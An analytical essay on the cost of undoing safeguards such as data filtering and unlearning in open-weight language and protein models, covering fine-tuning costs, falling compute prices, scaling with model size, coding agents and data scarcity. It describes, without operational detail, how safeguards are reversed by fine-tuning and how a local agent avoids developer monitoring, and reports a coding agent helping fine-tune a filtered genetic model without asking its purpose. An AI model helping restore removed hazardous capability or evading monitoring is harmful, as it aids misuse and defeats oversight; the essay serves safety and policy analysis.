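This calculation can include people who don't want to hurt anyone. A hobbyist who dislikes restrictions or a researcher testing a safeguard may find the cheapest method, and if they publish it, everyone else's cost falls. But if they keep it private, the low cost matters only if they are dangerous themselves. For a capability that people tend to restore in secret, the relevant figure is therefore the lowest cost among those who would misuse it, presumably a much smaller group.

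Designers of safeguards mostly accept that they can make a removed capability harder to restore but can't prevent its return. Glarou and Jaggi write that learning the unwanted subject through fine-tuning remains possible and that the goal is "to raise its cost". Qi and colleagues also think durable safeguards could do this, but they caution against relying on them too heavily in their current state.

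### What the longest test cost

*Deep Ignorance*, the longest published test of a filtered language model, used 10,000 fine-tuning steps. A blog post on open-weight safeguards and biological risk estimates that these steps cost about $200. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Aaron Maiwald and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50.

The two estimates seem to rest on different readings of what the reported 17 hours on two processors covered. At $5 per processor-hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues use, 34 processor-hours would cost $170, close to the blog post's figure. Maiwald and colleagues take the 17 hours to cover all four fine-tuning runs, which leaves fewer than ten processor-hours for each.

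Neither sum is the price of restoring the capability, because the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested were still resistant when the fine-tuning stopped. Maiwald and colleagues write that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100, but the experiment did not show this. Restoring the capability with the method O'Brien and colleagues used would cost at least as much as their run. A better method could cost less, so the lowest price might be above or below $200.

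Maiwald and colleagues measured a full recovery in their own protein models. For the largest, with 3 billion weights, it took 12 to 20 processor-hours, or $47 to $79 at $4 per hour. The range is wide because they tested that model at only four points during fine-tuning. Developers have sometimes cited data filtering to justify publishing weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). If undoing the filtering costs less than $80, that justification depends almost entirely on how hard the missing data are to get.

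### A price that falls every year

Mcmurchie (2026) writes in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that "Safety isn't backdated on earlier models". Meanwhile, the cost of computing tends to fall.

The author of the blog post takes two rates from Epoch AI. Hardware gives about 1.4 times as much performance per dollar each year, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI performance by a factor of about three. If both trends continue, effective costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year (1.4 × 3). To keep an adversary with budget B from undoing a safeguard for t years, the cost of undoing it today must be at least

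C = B × rᵗ,

where r is the factor by which costs fall each year. For a budget of $10,000 and three years of protection, the faster rate gives $10,000 × 4.2³, or about $741,000, which the author rounds to about $700,000. The slower rate gives about $27,000. Compared with the $200 test, a safeguard would have to be about 3,700 times as expensive to undo at the faster rate, and 137 times at the slower.

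By the same formula, if a safeguard costs C to undo today, someone with budget B could afford to undo it after ln(C/B)/ln(r) years. Making it ten times as expensive to undo adds 6.8 years at the slower rate but only 1.6 at the faster. DETER withstood about 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone. If that gain carried over to a hazardous subject, it would add nearly nine years at the slower rate and about two at the faster.

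These results depend heavily on r, and neither rate is certain. The author treats 1.4 as a minimum and calls 4.2 uncertain, because methods tend to improve in jumps. Prices can also rise for a while. *Data Quality Is the Compute Multiplier* (Morcos, 2026) reported that a widely used AI processor had become more expensive, though Morcos runs a company that sells a way to train models with less computing.

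The faster rate has a more basic problem, which is that its threefold improvement in methods refers to the computing needed to train a new model to a given standard. An adversary who fine-tunes published weights starts from an existing model, and better pre-training methods don't obviously reduce the computing needed to change it. The slower rate may therefore be the better guide to recovery cost, though that cost could drop suddenly whenever somebody finds a better attack, as Qi and colleagues did against TAR.

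The $10,000 budget and the three years are also only examples. The author doesn't try to work out how long society would need to prepare, and the $10,000 covers only computing. Someone who intends to build a biological weapon must also pay for laboratory work, and the author acknowledges that a person who can afford that may not be put off by another $10,000.

### The cost of starting from scratch

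Nobody would spend more on undoing a safeguard than on training an equivalent model from scratch, so the cost of training limits the useful strength of any safeguard.

That ceiling also falls, and here the faster rate applies, because training a new model can take full advantage of better methods. The blog post's example is a model trained on genetic data at an estimated cost of $10 million. At the faster rate, training an equivalent would cost less than $100,000 in a little over three years and less than $10,000 in a little under five. The post gives about four years and about six. At the slower rate, the cost would stay above $100,000 for more than 13 years.

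For small models, the ceiling can rule out a target. If a model costs $500,000 to train, no one has reason to spend $700,000 undoing a safeguard on it, so no safeguard can meet the three-year target at the faster rate.

The practical ceiling is probably lower than the compute needed to train the full model, because pre-training covers many subjects and an adversary may need only one. Undoing the safeguard on Shilov and colleagues' small Wikipedia model took nearly as much training as teaching it biology from scratch, but the biology text needed was only 2.5 per cent of the pre-training tokens.

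How much protection the ceiling allows depends on the kind of model. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, estimates that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, probably cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. At that rate, better hardware alone cuts the cost by a factor of up to 1.8 a year, somewhat faster than the blog post's floor. The paper also notes that three graduate students took four months to build an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3. A leading language model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a safeguard on one could be far more expensive to undo.

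### Whether larger models are more expensive to restore

The author of the blog post regards model size as the crux. If safeguards on larger models cost much more to undo, a small experiment could understate the protection available to a leading model. The post expresses this as

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)ᵏ,

where C₀ is the cost of undoing the safeguard on a model with N₀ weights, and C is the cost for a model with N weights. The exponent k describes how quickly the cost grows. If k is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to restore. That much would happen even if the safeguard withstood the same number of tokens at every size, because each token takes more computing in a larger model. A safeguard gets stronger with size, in tokens, only if k is above 1.

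The table shows the k needed to keep the cost above $10,000 for three years, starting from a known cost at 7 billion weights.

| Cost to undo at 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights, slower rate | 70 billion, faster rate | 700 billion, slower rate | 700 billion, faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

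The author wrote that there appeared to be no published measurements of how resistance changes with model size, for any safeguard or type of model. That was probably already wrong, because Rathi and Radford had published such measurements for filtering and unlearning at the start of 2026. The post seems to have come later, since it recommends a colleague's introduction to the subject, very likely the one The Counterfactual published in March. Rathi and Radford reported their results as a share of pre-training compute, which may be why the author did not recognise them as an answer.

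Two studies from autumn 2026 allow a rough estimate of k. The values below come from comparing the smallest and largest models listed, using the compute needed for recovery as a proxy for monetary cost.

| Safeguard | Range of weights | k | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone (medicine) | 113 million to 1.03 billion | 0.9 | Glarou and Jaggi |
| Filtering and RMU (medicine) | 113 million to 1.03 billion | 0.9 | Glarou and Jaggi |
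| Token filtering (medicine) | 113 million to 1.03 billion | 1.2 | Glarou and Jaggi |
| DETER (medicine) | 113 million to 1.03 billion | 1.8 | Glarou and Jaggi |
| Filtering (viral proteins) | 150 million to 3 billion | 1.2 to 1.5 | Maiwald and colleagues |

Maiwald and colleagues found that their larger models improved faster with each step of fine-tuning, but filtering had also removed more of these models' ability, and this greater loss outweighed the faster learning. The author had suspected that larger models might be easier to restore, since they learn more from each example, and Maiwald and colleagues had started with a similar hypothesis.

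DETER's 1.8 matches what a very large model would need at the faster rate only if the cost starts at $200, a figure that comes from a different safeguard with a different threshold. Undoing DETER in a model with about a billion weights took 2.09 million tokens, which comes to well under a dollar of computing at Maiwald and colleagues' prices. The growth may also slow down, since k was somewhere between 0.7 and 1.2 between the protein models with 650 million and 3 billion weights, lower than over the whole range.

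Glarou and Jaggi's results offer another hopeful sign. Strengthening DETER damages a model's general abilities, but larger models gained more resistance for the same damage. They say their findings do not establish this trend for hazardous subjects or for models larger than those they tested. Applying it to a model with 700 billion weights would mean extrapolating nearly 700-fold from their largest model.

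### Losing the barrier of expertise

Most people who might misuse a model have never fine-tuned one, and their lack of skill may have been a bigger obstacle than the price of computing. AI agents that write and run code are reducing the skill required.

In March 2026, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to fine-tune an open model whose developers had filtered hazardous material from its genetic training data. The work took a weekend and cost about $760. A specialist had earlier spent several weeks on a similar experiment. Righetti and colleagues report that the agent never refused the work or asked what it was for.

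The result was modest. The model got clearly better at predicting the data it was fine-tuned on, but its improvement on a small set of unseen data could have been chance (p = 0.10), although further training might have increased it. The comparison with the specialist is also unfair, because Lukosiute could draw on published work that had not existed before. Righetti and colleagues consider the danger low because other public models already did better on some of the relevant tasks. They also concede that an AI engineer is not a complete novice. Still, the experiment shows that one of the two kinds of expertise was no longer necessary, and agents have improved since then.

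Agents may also reduce the labour needed to find a fine-tuning method that works. A person working by trial and error needs to know which changes are worth trying. Qi and colleagues defeated two safeguards with minor adjustments of this kind, and Righetti and colleagues expect agents to automate such work soon. If they do, repeated attempts will require little labour as well as little computing, and the 59 attempts in the earlier example would no longer need an expert to supervise them.

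Using an agent to modify a model could give someone a chance to notice, because an agent that runs on its developer's servers leaves a record there, unlike fine-tuning on a private machine. Righetti and colleagues want developers to test whether their agents will help modify biological models, and to build safeguards against it. They expect harmful coding to be difficult to tell from legitimate coding, because the two look much alike. A person who ran an open-weight agent on their own machine would avoid the developer's monitoring.

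### When a newer model has nothing removed

Breakout time describes a single model, and people can switch to another. Casper said in late 2025 that powerful open models were arriving "every few weeks". If closed models stay about six months ahead, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* expects, an open model will probably match a closed one's hazardous capability about half a year later, and its developer may not have removed that capability. The easiest way to get it would then be to download the new model, however hard it is to restore the capability in the old one.

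The search for the lowest cost has to cover all available models, methods and people. If ten developers release comparable models and nine of them filter their data perfectly, the tenth model determines the lowest cost. The blog post calls this a single-defector problem and expresses doubt that anything would make developers around the world adopt even an excellent safeguard. A safeguard that took two years to invent might be irrelevant by the time it was ready.

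Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, as Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) accepts, although the company publishes weights itself. If prices stay the same, each new open model can therefore lower the cost of the cheapest route to a capability but can't raise it.

But how soon a replacement arrives depends on a fairly small number of companies. According to The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, Meta, once the strongest advocate of open weights, has kept its most capable model closed, while Chinese companies continue to publish theirs. Thinking Machines releases its models in stages and is studying whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. If the few leading developers all removed the same capability, or stopped publishing, a safeguard on an existing model could matter for much longer than six months.

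### Data that money can't easily buy

The best reply to the argument from cheap computing is that suitable data may be scarcer than computing. Every dollar figure above assumes that an adversary already has such data on the filtered subject. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge this assumption in their own estimate. They consider it reasonable for protein models, because most of the relevant data are public, but say it may not hold for other kinds of model.

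Training data can cost far more than computing. Righetti and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which took about $1 million of computing to train but learned from protein structures that came from decades of laboratory work costing about $12 billion. They think data may be a strong bottleneck for harmful biological tools, but are quite uncertain how strong.

However, anyone can download a public data collection, even one that cost $12 billion to produce. Scarcity helps only where the data do not yet exist or their owners restrict access. Righetti and colleagues therefore support controls on new and especially concerning biological datasets, such as checks on who wants them and why. They warn that agents could also assemble a useful dataset from information now scattered across many scientific articles.

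The protein experiments give some support to controlling data. The models needed examples from a particular family of viruses to become good at predicting its proteins, and did not readily work them out from other families. But withholding the data was only partly effective against a different skill, predicting the effects of mutations. Further training on permitted, non-viral data closed 63 per cent of the original gap on one set of tests of this skill and 33 per cent on another. An unfiltered model given the same extra training still did better, so the training did not fully make up for the missing data.

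### People whom a small cost would stop

A safeguard that costs $200 to undo won't stop a government or a well-funded group, but it may stop someone who wouldn't know where to begin or who would lose interest after the first failed attempt. The dollar cost is a poor measure of how well the safeguard deters such a person, because the obstacle is the effort and the uncertainty about whether the attempt has worked. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people may still lack the skill to fine-tune a language model, even if a suitable dataset is available.

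Copying is the main threat to this kind of protection, but it may be a smaller threat for filtered models than for models that are only trained to refuse hazardous requests. Refusals are easy to remove, and many people want to remove them for harmless reasons. Far fewer people have a reason to restore hazardous biology knowledge to a model, and those who succeed may not want to publicize it. As long as nobody shares a restored copy, each unskilled person has to do the work alone or find someone willing to help.
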